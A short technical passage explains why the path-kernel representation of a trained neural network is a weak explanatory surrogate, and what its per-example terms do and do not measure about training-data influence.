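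As a surrogate, the path kernel matches the network by construction. The formula holds equally well for a network that generalises and for one that has memorised random labels, so the match isn't evidence about how either one works. Computing the kernel for a new query also requires the weights from every step of training, which is 500 billion numbers for a network with 10 million weights trained for 50,000 steps. The cosine between gradients at the end of training requires only the final weights, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

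The individual terms are more useful than the match. Each one measures how much a training example changed the output for this query, given the path that training took, which is closer to a cause than a distance between representations is. It still isn't the effect of deleting the example, because without it the weights would have followed a different path and the other examples would have changed the output by different amounts.
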